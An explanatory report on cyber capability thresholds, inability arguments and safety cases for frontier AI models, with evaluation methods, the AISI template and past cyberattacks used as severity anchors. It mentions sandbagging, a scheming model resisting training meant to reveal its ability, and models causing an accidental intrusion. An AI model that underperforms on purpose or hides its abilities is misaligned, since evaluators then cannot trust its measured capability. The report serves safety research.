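# Cyber inability arguments and cyber capability thresholds for frontier AI models

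## Cyberattacks, capability thresholds and inability arguments

A cyber capability threshold is a stated level of hacking ability at which the developer of an AI model must add safeguards or stop. The companies that build frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, include such thresholds in published safety policies and test new models against them. For several years, the models tested below the thresholds, so developers could argue that a model was safe to release because, even without safeguards, it could not cause serious harm through cyberattacks. This is called an inability argument. Most cyber safety claims relied on it until early 2026, when it began to fail for the strongest models.

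### The stages of an attack

In a hypothetical attack, a criminal group wants to extort money from a regional maker of hospital equipment. It starts with reconnaissance, collecting employees' names and working out which of the firm's computers face the internet and what software they run. One of them, a server for remote working, has a vulnerability, which is a flaw that lets an outsider do something the software's designers never meant to allow. To use the flaw, the group needs an exploit, a piece of code or a procedure that turns the flaw into control of the machine. Once the group has an exploit that works on that particular server, it can gain initial access.

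The server holds little worth stealing, so the intruders raise their privileges from ordinary user to administrator and move from machine to machine until they reach the production database and the backups. Throughout, they need a hidden channel for sending commands and must avoid being noticed by anyone watching the network. Finally, they copy the files, encrypt the originals and demand payment. Security specialists call this sequence an attack chain. A bottleneck is a stage whose cost or difficulty limits how many attackers succeed.

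How hard each stage is depends on the target. If the firm had never installed a fix that the server's manufacturer issued months earlier, the group could probably reuse a published exploit. Against a fully updated server, it might need a zero-day, a flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Finding a zero-day usually takes far more skill than reusing a public exploit. A firm that keeps its systems up to date and actively defends them is a hardened target. A model that can break into the equipment maker when its systems are neglected may fail when they are hardened, so a claim that a model "can hack a company" is not very informative unless it specifies how well the company is defended.

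### How evaluators measure cyber ability

Evaluators can't test a model by having it attack a real target such as a hospital supplier, so they use proxy tasks that stand in for the real ability. Question sets are the cheapest kind, but they test knowledge, and a model may correctly explain what privilege escalation is without being able to carry it out. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, the model has to act by retrieving a hidden string from a vulnerable system. A computer can mark the result because the model either produces the string or does not.

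Short tasks of this sort vary widely in difficulty. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute sorted 70 of them by the human experience they require. Eighteen were feasible for a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst. Another 25 required an apprentice with one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight an expert with ten or more. An average score across such a suite can hide the differences between levels, since a model may pass the easier tasks and fail nearly all of the hardest ones.

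The AI Security Institute came to find CTFs too narrow. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, listed their lack of realism, limited complexity and poor representation of defensive monitoring. A cyber range is a more ambitious alternative, a simulated network in which a model can attempt a multi-step attack from start to finish. One of the institute's ranges, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The attack begins at the point of initial access, so the range leaves out the reconnaissance that came first in the invented case. In mid-2026 the institute's ranges also lacked active defenders and any penalty for setting off alerts, so completing one is mainly evidence of what a model can do against poorly defended networks. Failure is also hard to interpret, because a model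 that stalls at step 11 may lack the hacking skill for step 12 or may have lost track of a long plan.

None of these tests measures uplift, which is how much a model improves on what an attacker could do without it. To measure it, evaluators need to compare people working with the model to people working without it. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* lists these human uplift experiments as one option alongside automated tests. The experiments take more time and money than running a model through a CTF suite.

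A model's score on any test depends on elicitation, which is the use of tools, prompting and training to draw out its full ability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, testers use the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps). OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because users may later find better methods. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, which favors a developer making an inability argument. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

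### What a threshold does

A threshold links a level of ability to an obligation. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It describes how a model could contribute to such harm, then sets two thresholds. The High threshold covers abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model at that level. The Critical threshold covers abilities that open a new kind of route, and it requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

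In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

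These thresholds are described in words, and no test directly measures a term like "reasonably hardened". OpenAI therefore sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, which are scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may have reached the level described. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the scores and can order deeper investigation before making a judgement based on all the evidence. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and it too must infer real-world ability from test scores. Developers can allow for errors in this inference, and for further progress, by leaving a safety margin between the measured ability and the threshold.

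### Safety cases and the arguments inside them

A safety framework is a policy for all of a company's models, while a safety case concerns one system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. The practice spread through industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics objected that fixed design rules did not push companies to assess safety comprehensively. The developer bears the burden of proof, since the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

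Each safety case has an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. An objective might be that the chance of the system causing an event with a thousand or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year. The scope specifies who can use the model and under what conditions the argument holds. According to Buhl and colleagues, a developer that shows its model falls below the thresholds in its framework must also justify those thresholds, by explaining why a model below them poses no unacceptable risk. Critics say the method creates false assurance because adequate cases are very hard to write or review. There is little empirical evidence on how well it works.

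In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort safety arguments into four types: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. To make an inability argument, a red team plays the attacker and identifies ways people could use the unrestricted model to cause harm. The team then designs proxy tasks that any model able to carry out these harmful plans could also do. If the model fails the tasks even after being trained to do them, the developer infers that it cannot carry out the plans. The inference holds only if the red team is about as inventive as real attackers, which Clymer and colleagues consider difficult to justify, and only if the model does not become able to do the tasks while it is in use.

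In a control argument, developers accept that the model might have the dangerous ability but claim that measures around it, such as monitoring, prevent the harm. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could do damage but reliably behaves as its developers intend, for instance by refusing harmful requests even when users try to jailbreak it. Deference, which Clymer and colleagues reserve for much more powerful systems, means relying on the judgement of credible AI advisers. Developers usually protect against misuse with a mix of trained refusals, monitoring and limits on access, and a "safeguard argument" is the claim that such protections keep a capable model safe. Where there is no malicious user and the model itself takes harmful actions, safety has to depend more on the model's good behaviour.

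If thieves copy a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, and run it on their own machines, monitoring and account bans no longer apply, and the thieves can often train the refusals away. A safeguard argument then no longer holds, but a sound inability argument still does because it never relied on those protections.

### Why inability came first and why it expires

Early developers had good reason to prefer the inability argument. It relied on capability tests they were already running, and it did not require them to predict how determined attackers would probe a refusal system or to understand a model's motives. The AI Security Institute describes inability as the implicit argument whenever anyone uses capability tests to show that a system is safe. As late as April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not yet capable enough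 to pose severe risks in areas such as cybersecurity.

An inability argument weakens well before a model reaches a capability threshold. Slightly unrealistic tests or mediocre elicitation matter little when a model fails nearly every beginner's task, but once it passes most of the expert tasks, either flaw could change the conclusion, as could an error in placing the threshold. The AI Security Institute therefore holds that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the threshold, and that more capable models will need further arguments, such as ones about safeguards.

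Progress has been quick enough to make this a matter of months. The institute tracks a model's "time horizon", the length of cybersecurity task it can complete at a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes human experts. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 revised the figure to 4.7 months for tasks completed with 80% reliability. At the first rate, the horizon grows a little under threefold in a year, and at the second, almost sixfold. If a developer's model could complete four-hour tasks and the developer had set its danger threshold at sixteen hours, the model would reach the threshold in sixteen months at the earlier rate and in a little over nine at the later one.

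By late 2026, developers could no longer make an inability argument for the strongest models. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which meets the company's highest cybersecurity threshold, Critical, and based its case for release on safeguards (*Path to Astra*, 2026). In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had beaten the institute's hardest cyber range in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. The test had no security team watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. These limitations are reasons for caution in drawing conclusions about attacks on well-defended companies, but they do not restore the inability argument.

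### Three things a cyber threshold might target

"Dangerous cyber capability" can refer to at least three changes in the world, and a developer writing a threshold has to choose among them.

The first is help for novices, which lets people with little skill complete attacks they previously could not. The AI Security Institute gives the example of a system that helps a technical non-expert find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The harm comes from having more people who can carry out attacks. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons is explicitly of this kind, since it concerns meaningful help to "novice" actors, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

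A threshold might instead address how much a model speeds up experts who could already carry out the attack. In a test that Digital Today reported, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved a reverse-engineering task (working out how a program functions by taking it apart) in 10 minutes and 22 seconds. The institute thought a human expert might need about 12 hours, which would make the model about 70 times faster on that task. The gain on a whole operation could be far smaller. If those 12 hours were part of a 100-hour intrusion, the attackers would still need about 88 hours.

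The remaining target is scale, meaning the number of operations an attacker can run or the size of each. A skilled group can manage only a limited number of intrusions at once because each one needs a person's attention. If a model can run them unattended, the limit becomes the cost of computing. Thesis9 reports an estimated cost of $50 for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through the institute's hardest range. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity falls in this category because it refers to scaling cyber operations.

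A model can improve a lot in one of these areas and barely improve in another. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raised the possibility that AI systems will "massively boost humans" before they automate attacks. If so, a model could become dangerous before it reached a threshold defined by automation. Conversely, a model that ran thousands of crude attacks on neglected servers could do great damage in total without teaching an expert anything.

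## The UK AI Safety Institute's template for a cyber inability argument

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out step by step how a developer could argue from test scores that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Developers had mostly left this argument implicit. Researchers from the UK AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) and the Centre for the Governance of AI published the template in November 2024 as a proof of concept, using a hypothetical model. It is useful mainly because it states the intermediate steps, so a reviewer can dispute each one.

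### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

The template uses a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, which safety engineers draw as a tree. A claim is a statement about the world, such as "this model cannot help an amateur find flaws in a power company's software". Claims near the top of the tree are too broad for any single observation to prove, while those at the bottom are narrow enough for a test result, a log or an expert's written opinion to support directly.

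Arguments are the inferences that join one level to the next, and Goemans and colleagues rely mainly on two kinds. Decomposition breaks a claim into parts. For example, if cyber risk consists of risks A, B and C, and each is acceptable, then cyber risk is acceptable. Substitution replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to check, so that "the model is bad at finding vulnerabilities" becomes "the model fails this set of vulnerability-finding tasks". Both kinds need an extra assumption, which the notation records as a side-claim. The decomposition holds only if there is no risk D and the three acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one, and the substitution holds only if the tasks resemble real work.

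A defeater is a specific reason to doubt that the evidence supports a claim. The template lists eight. The authors leave several unanswered because they expect a real safety case to set out a remedy for each.

### From "no unacceptable cyber risk" to a test score

The top claim in the cyber tree is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template divides this into claims about conventional attacks, which use well-understood techniques that have already been observed, and novel attacks, which would use AI in currently unknown ways. Developers can list the ways a model might help with conventional attacks and test for each, but the claim about novel attacks depends on watching for them after release, because unknown methods can't be listed in advance.

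The conventional branch continues with risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the running example, an AI model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, such as energy, water or telecommunications. Other risk models would involve other attackers, or other methods such as writing malware. A developer has to test at least the "easiest" risk models, which require the least sophisticated abilities.

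The next step is to choose proxy tasks. The template has two suites of capture-the-flag challenges, one for discovering vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. In a discovery task, the model might have to identify which file in a program contains a flaw, and then which lines. Each suite has pass marks that correspond to the abilities of different kinds of human attacker. To set the marks, evaluators need to know how these attackers score without the model, preferably from experiments and otherwise from expert estimates.

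The developer can then run the tasks as fully automated tests, automated tests with a person giving hints, or human uplift experiments. Goemans and colleagues think more than one setup is needed because they cover different routes to harm. An amateur who types questions into a chat window may get little out of a model, while someone with technical skill can build an agent around the same model and get much more. The bottom level of the tree is a statement of the result, for example that the model did not score higher than the baseline for a "Cybersecurity Apprentice". A second reviewer checks the result, and the developer must also show that elicitation was adequate.

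### The ladder of attackers

The apprentice is one of seven types of attacker, which Goemans and colleagues rank by ability.

| Attacker | Skill | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| Non-technical novice | No technical, coding or security expertise; for example, a disgruntled worker | Up to $1,000 and several weeks |
| Technical non-expert | Some technical skill but little or no knowledge of cybersecurity; for example, a data analyst | Up to $1,000 and several weeks |
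| Cybersecurity apprentice | One to three years' professional experience; for example, a less-skilled hacker for hire | Up to $1,000 and several weeks |
| Cybersecurity practitioner | Three to ten years' professional experience and a technical specialism | Up to $1,000, plus the ability to adapt commercial AI-enabled tools for testing defences |
| Cybersecurity expert | No definition | No definition |
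| Moderately resourced nation state | Many people with expertise across the field; includes commercial intrusion companies | $1 million to $10 million and several months |
| Well-resourced nation state | Top expertise across the field, with state-level infrastructure | $10 million to $1 billion and years |

The template defines uplift as using a model to raise an attacker's ability to that of a higher tier. A data analyst who performs like an apprentice when using the model has received uplift, but one who gets only halfway there has not. This gives evaluators a definite but coarse threshold to test against. If a practitioner works ten times faster with a model but still can't do what an expert does, the model has provided no uplift under this definition.

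The tiers are also uneven. The bottom four have the same budget and differ mainly in skill, but the moderately resourced state has at least a thousand times the practitioner's budget. The only tier between those two is the expert, which the template does not define. The institute later used ten years' experience to define an expert, but the template has no similar criterion, so a developer whose model helps practitioners has no stated expert level to compare them with.

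### A worked example with invented scores

Suppose a developer assembles 50 vulnerability-discovery tasks. Half involve web applications, and half involve compiled programs, which are harder for people to inspect because the source code is missing. Groups of non-experts and apprentices attempt the tasks with only internet search, and other groups of non-experts attempt them with the model. The scores below are invented.

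| Who attempted the tasks | Web applications (of 25) | Compiled programs (of 25) | Total (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, search only | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Apprentices, search only | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Non-experts with the model in a chat window | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| Non-experts with the model as an agent that runs code and retries | 20 | 4 | 24 |

If the developer tests only the chat window, the non-experts average 16, compared with 6 on their own and 20 for the apprentices. The model has not raised them to the apprentices' tier, so the claim appears to hold and the developer can move up the tree towards release. But when other non-experts use the same model as an agent, they average 24, so the claim is false and a developer that ran only the first test would have reached the wrong conclusion.

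The choice of tasks can reverse the result even if the tools stay the same. Even in the chat window, non-experts beat apprentices on web applications by 15 to 11. The apprentices are ahead overall only because of the compiled programs, where the model doesn't help. The developer would have found uplift if it had used only web tasks, and it could have made the model look even safer by adding more compiled programs. The right mix depends on the target. If most of an infrastructure operator's exposed systems are web applications, an attacker will target those, and the total out of 50 is the wrong figure to use.

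The bottom claim, that non-experts with the model "did not score higher" than the apprentice baseline, would be true even if they scored exactly 20. But they would then have reached the apprentices' level, which is how the template defines uplift.

### Where the argument can fail

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to estimate how likely each of the template's eight defeaters is to hold. They ran 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, each with an assigned role such as economist or futurist. The copies gave probabilities in up to five rounds and saw a summary of one another's answers between rounds.

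| Reason for doubt | Remedy suggested by Goemans and colleagues | Estimate by Barrett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Novel attacks do harm faster than monitoring can catch them | None | 71% |
| Developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down | None | 67% |
| Attack methods stay secret for national security reasons | Work with government cyber agencies | 69% |
| Evaluators choose tasks the model does badly | Outside validation, or a common task standard | 66% |
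| Combined scores hide real abilities | Outside validation, or a common task standard | 68% |
| Other people improve the model in ways evaluators cannot see | Conservative thresholds | 62% |
| Attackers have better training data than evaluators | Conservative thresholds | 73% |
| A scheming model resists attempts to train out its true ability | Watch for sudden jumps in ability across a model family | 19% |

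Seven of the eight estimates fall between 62% and 73%, too close together to rank the defeaters. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but this consistency is little evidence of accuracy. Barrett and colleagues expect that more work on a real safety case would reduce or remove most of the defeaters. The estimates are best read as a sign of how unfinished the template is.

The list omits a large assumption. Goemans and colleagues reason that if an AI model can't enable the easiest risk models, there is unlikely to be serious concern elsewhere. This would be fair for a human hacker, who will rarely manage to exploit a difficult flaw if they can't exploit a simple one. But an AI model's usefulness depends partly on who is using it. A data analyst may fail because they don't know what to ask or can't recognise a wrong answer, while an expert gets valuable help from the same system.

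Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), for example, reports that in July 2026 researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms: HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. The case shows how much a model can help with tasks above the lower tiers, and a trial with data analysts would not have measured that help. It does not refute the assumption, though, because that would take a model that fails the easy tasks but still helps with the hard ones.

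The running example also isn't the easiest risk model, because it pairs a weak attacker with critical infrastructure rather than a "soft target", the template's term for anything less protected. A model might be no help to a data analyst attacking a power grid but still enable one to break into a dental practice's systems. The difference in protection may be smaller than the definitions suggest, though. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. In *Cyber chief*, a warning from late 2026, the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for longstanding weaknesses that AI can find.

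Task selection can be biased even when everyone involved is honest. Barrett and colleagues describe writing a safety case as motivated reasoning, because the developer sets out to show that its own system is safe. In the invented example, the developer could change the result with a reasonable-sounding decision to include more compiled programs. Outside validators would help most if they could add their own tasks as well as approve the developer's list.

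Weak elicitation is harder to rule out, because the required effort depends on the attacker. For an unsophisticated attacker, Goemans and colleagues accept modest elicitation. For a sophisticated one, evaluators should keep improving prompts, tools and training until the model stops failing for trivial reasons and further work brings little gain. This distinction may not last long after release, since amateurs can end up with free access to an agent that took specialists months to build. A state might also train the model on a private database of vulnerabilities that no evaluator has seen. To account for these risks, Goemans and colleagues propose setting thresholds conservatively to leave a safety margin, but they don't say how large it should be. In the invented example, better tools added eight tasks, twice the safety margin of four.

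According to the 2024 template, models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, which was also less relevant to a case about human misuse. The template proposes checking for it by training the model on worked solutions, which should improve the performance of a model that had been holding back. The check can miss hidden ability if the solutions use a method that doesn't suit the model, or if the training doesn't carry over to new tasks.

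Even if each of these doubts is small, they add up. The template treats every claim as either true or false, which the paper presenting it lists as a limitation. Barrett and colleagues calculated how sure a developer would need to be of each part in a fragment of the tree with seven parts, all of which must hold. If the parts are independent and each holds with probability *p*, the whole holds with probability *p*⁷. For 95% confidence in the whole, *p* must be about 99.3%. A developer who is 95% sure of each part can be only about 70% sure of the conclusion, and the full template has many more than seven parts. Confidence would be higher if several independent lines of evidence supported the same claim. Safety practitioners tend to distrust such calculations. In a survey of 19 practitioners cited by Barrett and colleagues, 13 viewed them negatively and one positively.

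The top claim contains no number. Goemans and colleagues chose the word "unacceptable" because they thought nobody could yet measure the risk well enough to compare it with a figure, and giving one would make the argument look more rigorous than the evidence allows. They also assume that someone else has already decided what risk is acceptable, taking the model's benefits into account. The AI Security Institute likewise left open where thresholds should lie. As a result, two reviewers could accept every test score and still disagree about whether to release the model. In practice the apprentice baseline serves as the threshold, but the template contains no estimate of the damage that would result if many data analysts could hack as well as apprentices, or nearly as well.

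The template explicitly limits uplift to gains in skill. It leaves out models that let attackers strike more often or on a larger scale, and AI systems that attack without human direction, which the paper treated as speculative in 2024. In July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The conventional branch of the template does not cover such an accident because there is no human attacker whose tier could rise.

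### Novel attacks and the cryptography findings of 2026

Goemans and colleagues word the claim about conventional attacks so that it holds "even absent safeguards". But they support their claim that the model "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks" with evidence that the developer is monitoring the model's use and the wider threat landscape, will revise the safety case if a new danger appears, and can take the model offline in an emergency. These are safeguards on a model that may well be capable, so this half of the inability argument is a safeguard argument, and like any other it fails once outsiders have the weights.

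The two branches also do not cover every attack. The template defines a conventional attack as one that is both well understood and currently observed, and a novel attack as one that uses an unknown method. An attack that academics have described in detail but that no one has yet carried out fits neither definition. The template nonetheless treats it as logically true that every attack is either conventional or novel, because it considers the two to be opposites.

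Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), three safety specialists at the University of York, raise a more basic objection in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They say the claim about novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument to explain why the evidence is enough. The notation's main purpose is to provide that explanation.

Barrett and colleagues had already sketched such an argument a year earlier, with illustrative figures. In their version, the developer detects any novel attack within a day, revises the safety case, and takes the model offline within a day of finding that the case no longer holds. The whole process takes at most seven days. The argument is that no past novel attack has caused more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection, so an AI-enabled one would not either. Its weakness is that attackers try to stay hidden, and some exploit flaws for long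 periods before anyone notices. Barrett and colleagues thought this objection quite likely to stand, in which case the argument fails.

In December 2026, something close to a real case arose for this branch. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies withheld their methods and did not report any attack that used the weaknesses. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies had said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (NSA). *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC called the discovery new and valid.

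The template expresses doubt that developers could test for attacks of an unknown kind, but in this case testers found the problem before release rather than through later monitoring. They found it because both companies deliberately test their models' cryptographic abilities. Testing before release can therefore cover part of the novel branch, but only in fields that someone has thought to test.

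The emergency protocol would have been of little use. The weaknesses have always existed in the mathematics, and Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that laboratories outside the US are also doing research. Taking one company's model offline might delay the next discovery, but vulnerable systems would stay vulnerable until their owners changed their cryptography. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" that change. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to complete their own switch in the first half of 2027. A seven-day limit makes sense if the danger ends when the model is switched off, but here the danger lasts for months at best.

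Monitoring might miss such an attack, because an attacker could decrypt intercepted messages on their own computers, if the weakness allowed it, and leave no trace on the victim's network. According to Martin, the NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Other developers could not include the affected algorithms in their risk models unless they had similar contacts. This is a new form of the template's defeater about undisclosed methods, in which AI companies are among those keeping the secret.

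The two companies responded by restricting access to the findings, tightening security around their most capable models and strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop attacks on widely used cryptography. For this kind of novel attack, they were now relying on safeguards instead of the models' inability.

### The critique from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues also criticise frontier AI safety cases more broadly. Most start with a finished model and depend on whether tests reveal anything dangerous. In aerospace or nuclear power, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until the system goes out of service. They identify hazards, remove those they can, reduce the rest and record who has accepted the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues note that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development,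 and that tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one part of the case.

AI developers justify using safety cases by pointing to their success in other industries, and that justification fails if they adopt the name without the method. Feakins and colleagues see a danger of "paper safety", in which the document is used only to approve a decision already made, and cite the official review into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. They do not claim that the template was intended for this, and they credit the AI work with rigorous evaluation methods.

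Goemans and colleagues had partly answered this critique before it was made. They limited their template to deployment decisions and expected later safety cases to inform decisions about training. The AI Security Institute also said that a full safety case would cover matters the template omits, such as an organisation's safety culture and staff training. The template covers monitoring and revision after release, but not development. That gap matters less for an inability argument than for other kinds, because if a model can't help an attacker, how its developer built it matters little.

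Development matters more once a developer wants to keep a model below a threshold as its general abilities grow. Feakins and colleagues mention changes to training that limit a model's knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The same approach would be harder in cybersecurity, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to find flaws in software as to write or repair it. The sample safety case by Feakins and colleagues covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as models that deceive their developers, so it gives no direct guidance on this overlap.

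## Past cyberattacks as yardsticks of severe harm

The AI Security Institute's template does not specify how much damage would make a cyber risk unacceptable. One way to fill this gap is to use a past incident as a severity anchor, an example of how much harm a threshold should prevent. Developers also study past attacks to learn which skills the attackers needed, and so which skills to test models for. Both uses depend on knowing how much damage the attacks did and why they did not do more.

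### Six attacks and their costs

NotPetya was the most expensive of the six attacks. In June 2017, according to the US and British governments, Russian military intelligence hid destructive code in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program popular with Ukrainian businesses. The code looked like ransomware, but victims could not get their files back by paying. It spread between machines using stolen passwords and EternalBlue, an exploit that the NSA had developed and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked. Three months before the attack, Microsoft had issued a fix for the flaw that EternalBlue used.

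The usual estimate of NotPetya's damage is $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that a former official confirmed to the journalist Andy Greenberg for *The Untold Story of NotPetya, the Most Devastating Cyberattack in History* (2018). The White House did not publish its method. The losses Greenberg lists at six companies, from $870 million at Merck to $129 million at Reckitt Benckiser, add up to about $2.3 billion, so most of the total must come from elsewhere. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023) estimates that customers of the companies directly hit lost a further $7.3 billion, which makes the White House figure plausible.

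NotPetya spread through internal networks rather than searching the whole internet for victims, so it mainly hit firms with some connection to Ukraine. Luck also limited the damage. The shipping company Maersk rebuilt its network from the only surviving copy of a crucial directory, which was on a server in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected.

WannaCry had used the same exploit a month earlier. This ransomware, which the US government blamed on North Korea, spread by itself to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Because of a design mistake, each copy tried to contact an unregistered web address and shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address on the first day, which stopped most of the spread. Cyence, a firm that modelled cyber risk for insurers, estimated the cost at $4 billion within days and at $8 billion by July,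 when it put NotPetya's cost at only $850 million, less than a tenth of the White House figure. Britain's health department later estimated that WannaCry had cost the National Health Service £92 million, mostly for IT work after the attack.

The attacks on Ukraine's power grid did much less economic damage. In December 2015, intruders who had spent months studying the networks of three distribution companies opened circuit breakers remotely, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Staff restored power within about six hours, partly by driving to substations and closing the breakers by hand. There is no widely accepted estimate of the loss, but a rough ceiling is $135 million, assuming that every customer lost power for six hours and that each hour cost a generous $100 per customer. In December 2016, a second attack used malware to operate the breakers and blacked out part of Kyiv for about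 an hour. Joe Slowik, in *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2019), argued that the attackers had also tried to disable protective equipment, which could have led to physical damage, but that this attempt failed because of errors in their code.

In May 2021, the criminal group DarkSide entered the network of Colonial Pipeline, which supplied about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. It used the password to an old remote-access account that required no second login step. DarkSide encrypted business systems, and Colonial shut down the pipeline as a precaution, restarting it five days later. Colonial paid a $4.4 million ransom, of which the US Justice Department recovered about $2.3 million. These figures are reliable because they record actual payments, but they leave out the cost of the fuel shortages, for which there is no accepted total.

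In February 2024, criminals used stolen login details to enter the systems of Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims for American hospitals and pharmacies, through a remote-access portal that also lacked a second login step. They spent nine days inside before encrypting the company's systems. Its owner, UnitedHealth, reported costs of about $3.1 billion for 2024. That figure comes from company accounts, so it is firmer than a modelled estimate, but it excludes the losses of hospitals and doctors whose payments stopped. UnitedHealth reduced those losses by advancing the hospitals and doctors roughly $9 billion.

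A 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades cyber incidents, estimated that the attack cost the UK £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. It modelled the lost car production and the effects on suppliers and dealers. Damage to factory equipment would have slowed recovery, and the estimate assumed there was none.

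None of these attacks is known to have killed more than 50 people, though deaths are hard to count when an attack delays treatment for patients who are already ill. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) compared patients at US hospitals during ransomware attacks with patients at other times and at other hospitals. It estimated that the many attacks from 2016 to 2021 killed a total of between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people.

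### The harm levels in company policy and state law

By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company says it set the bar high so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and that its safeguards also address many lesser harms. OpenAI uses this definition to help decide which risks to track. A model reaches the High threshold based on its capabilities, so OpenAI does not have to predict harm on that scale before adding safeguards.

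The state laws use much lower figures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property, in a single incident (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The amended version of New York's RAISE Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same definition and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

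The threshold number of people changed while legislators were drafting both laws. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original RAISE Act set the threshold at 100 or more people or at least $1 billion. A California State Assembly bill analysis describes an earlier version of SB 53 with a threshold of more than 100 people. The $1 billion figure stayed almost the same. Jackson, Raman and colleagues report in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) that xAI's policy also uses it, defining a catastrophic event as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure.

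The table compares the six attacks with these amounts, taking $200 billion as the lowest reasonable reading of "hundreds of billions".

| Attack | Estimated loss | Compared with $1 billion | Share of $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | 10 times | 5% |
| WannaCry, 2017 | $4 billion to $8 billion | 4 to 8 times | 2% to 4% |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $3.1 billion | 3.1 times | 1.6% |
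| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | $2.5 billion | 2.5 times | 1.3% |
| Ukraine's grid, 2015 | Under $135 million | Below | Under 0.1% |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | $4.4 million ransom; no accepted total | Unknown | Unknown |

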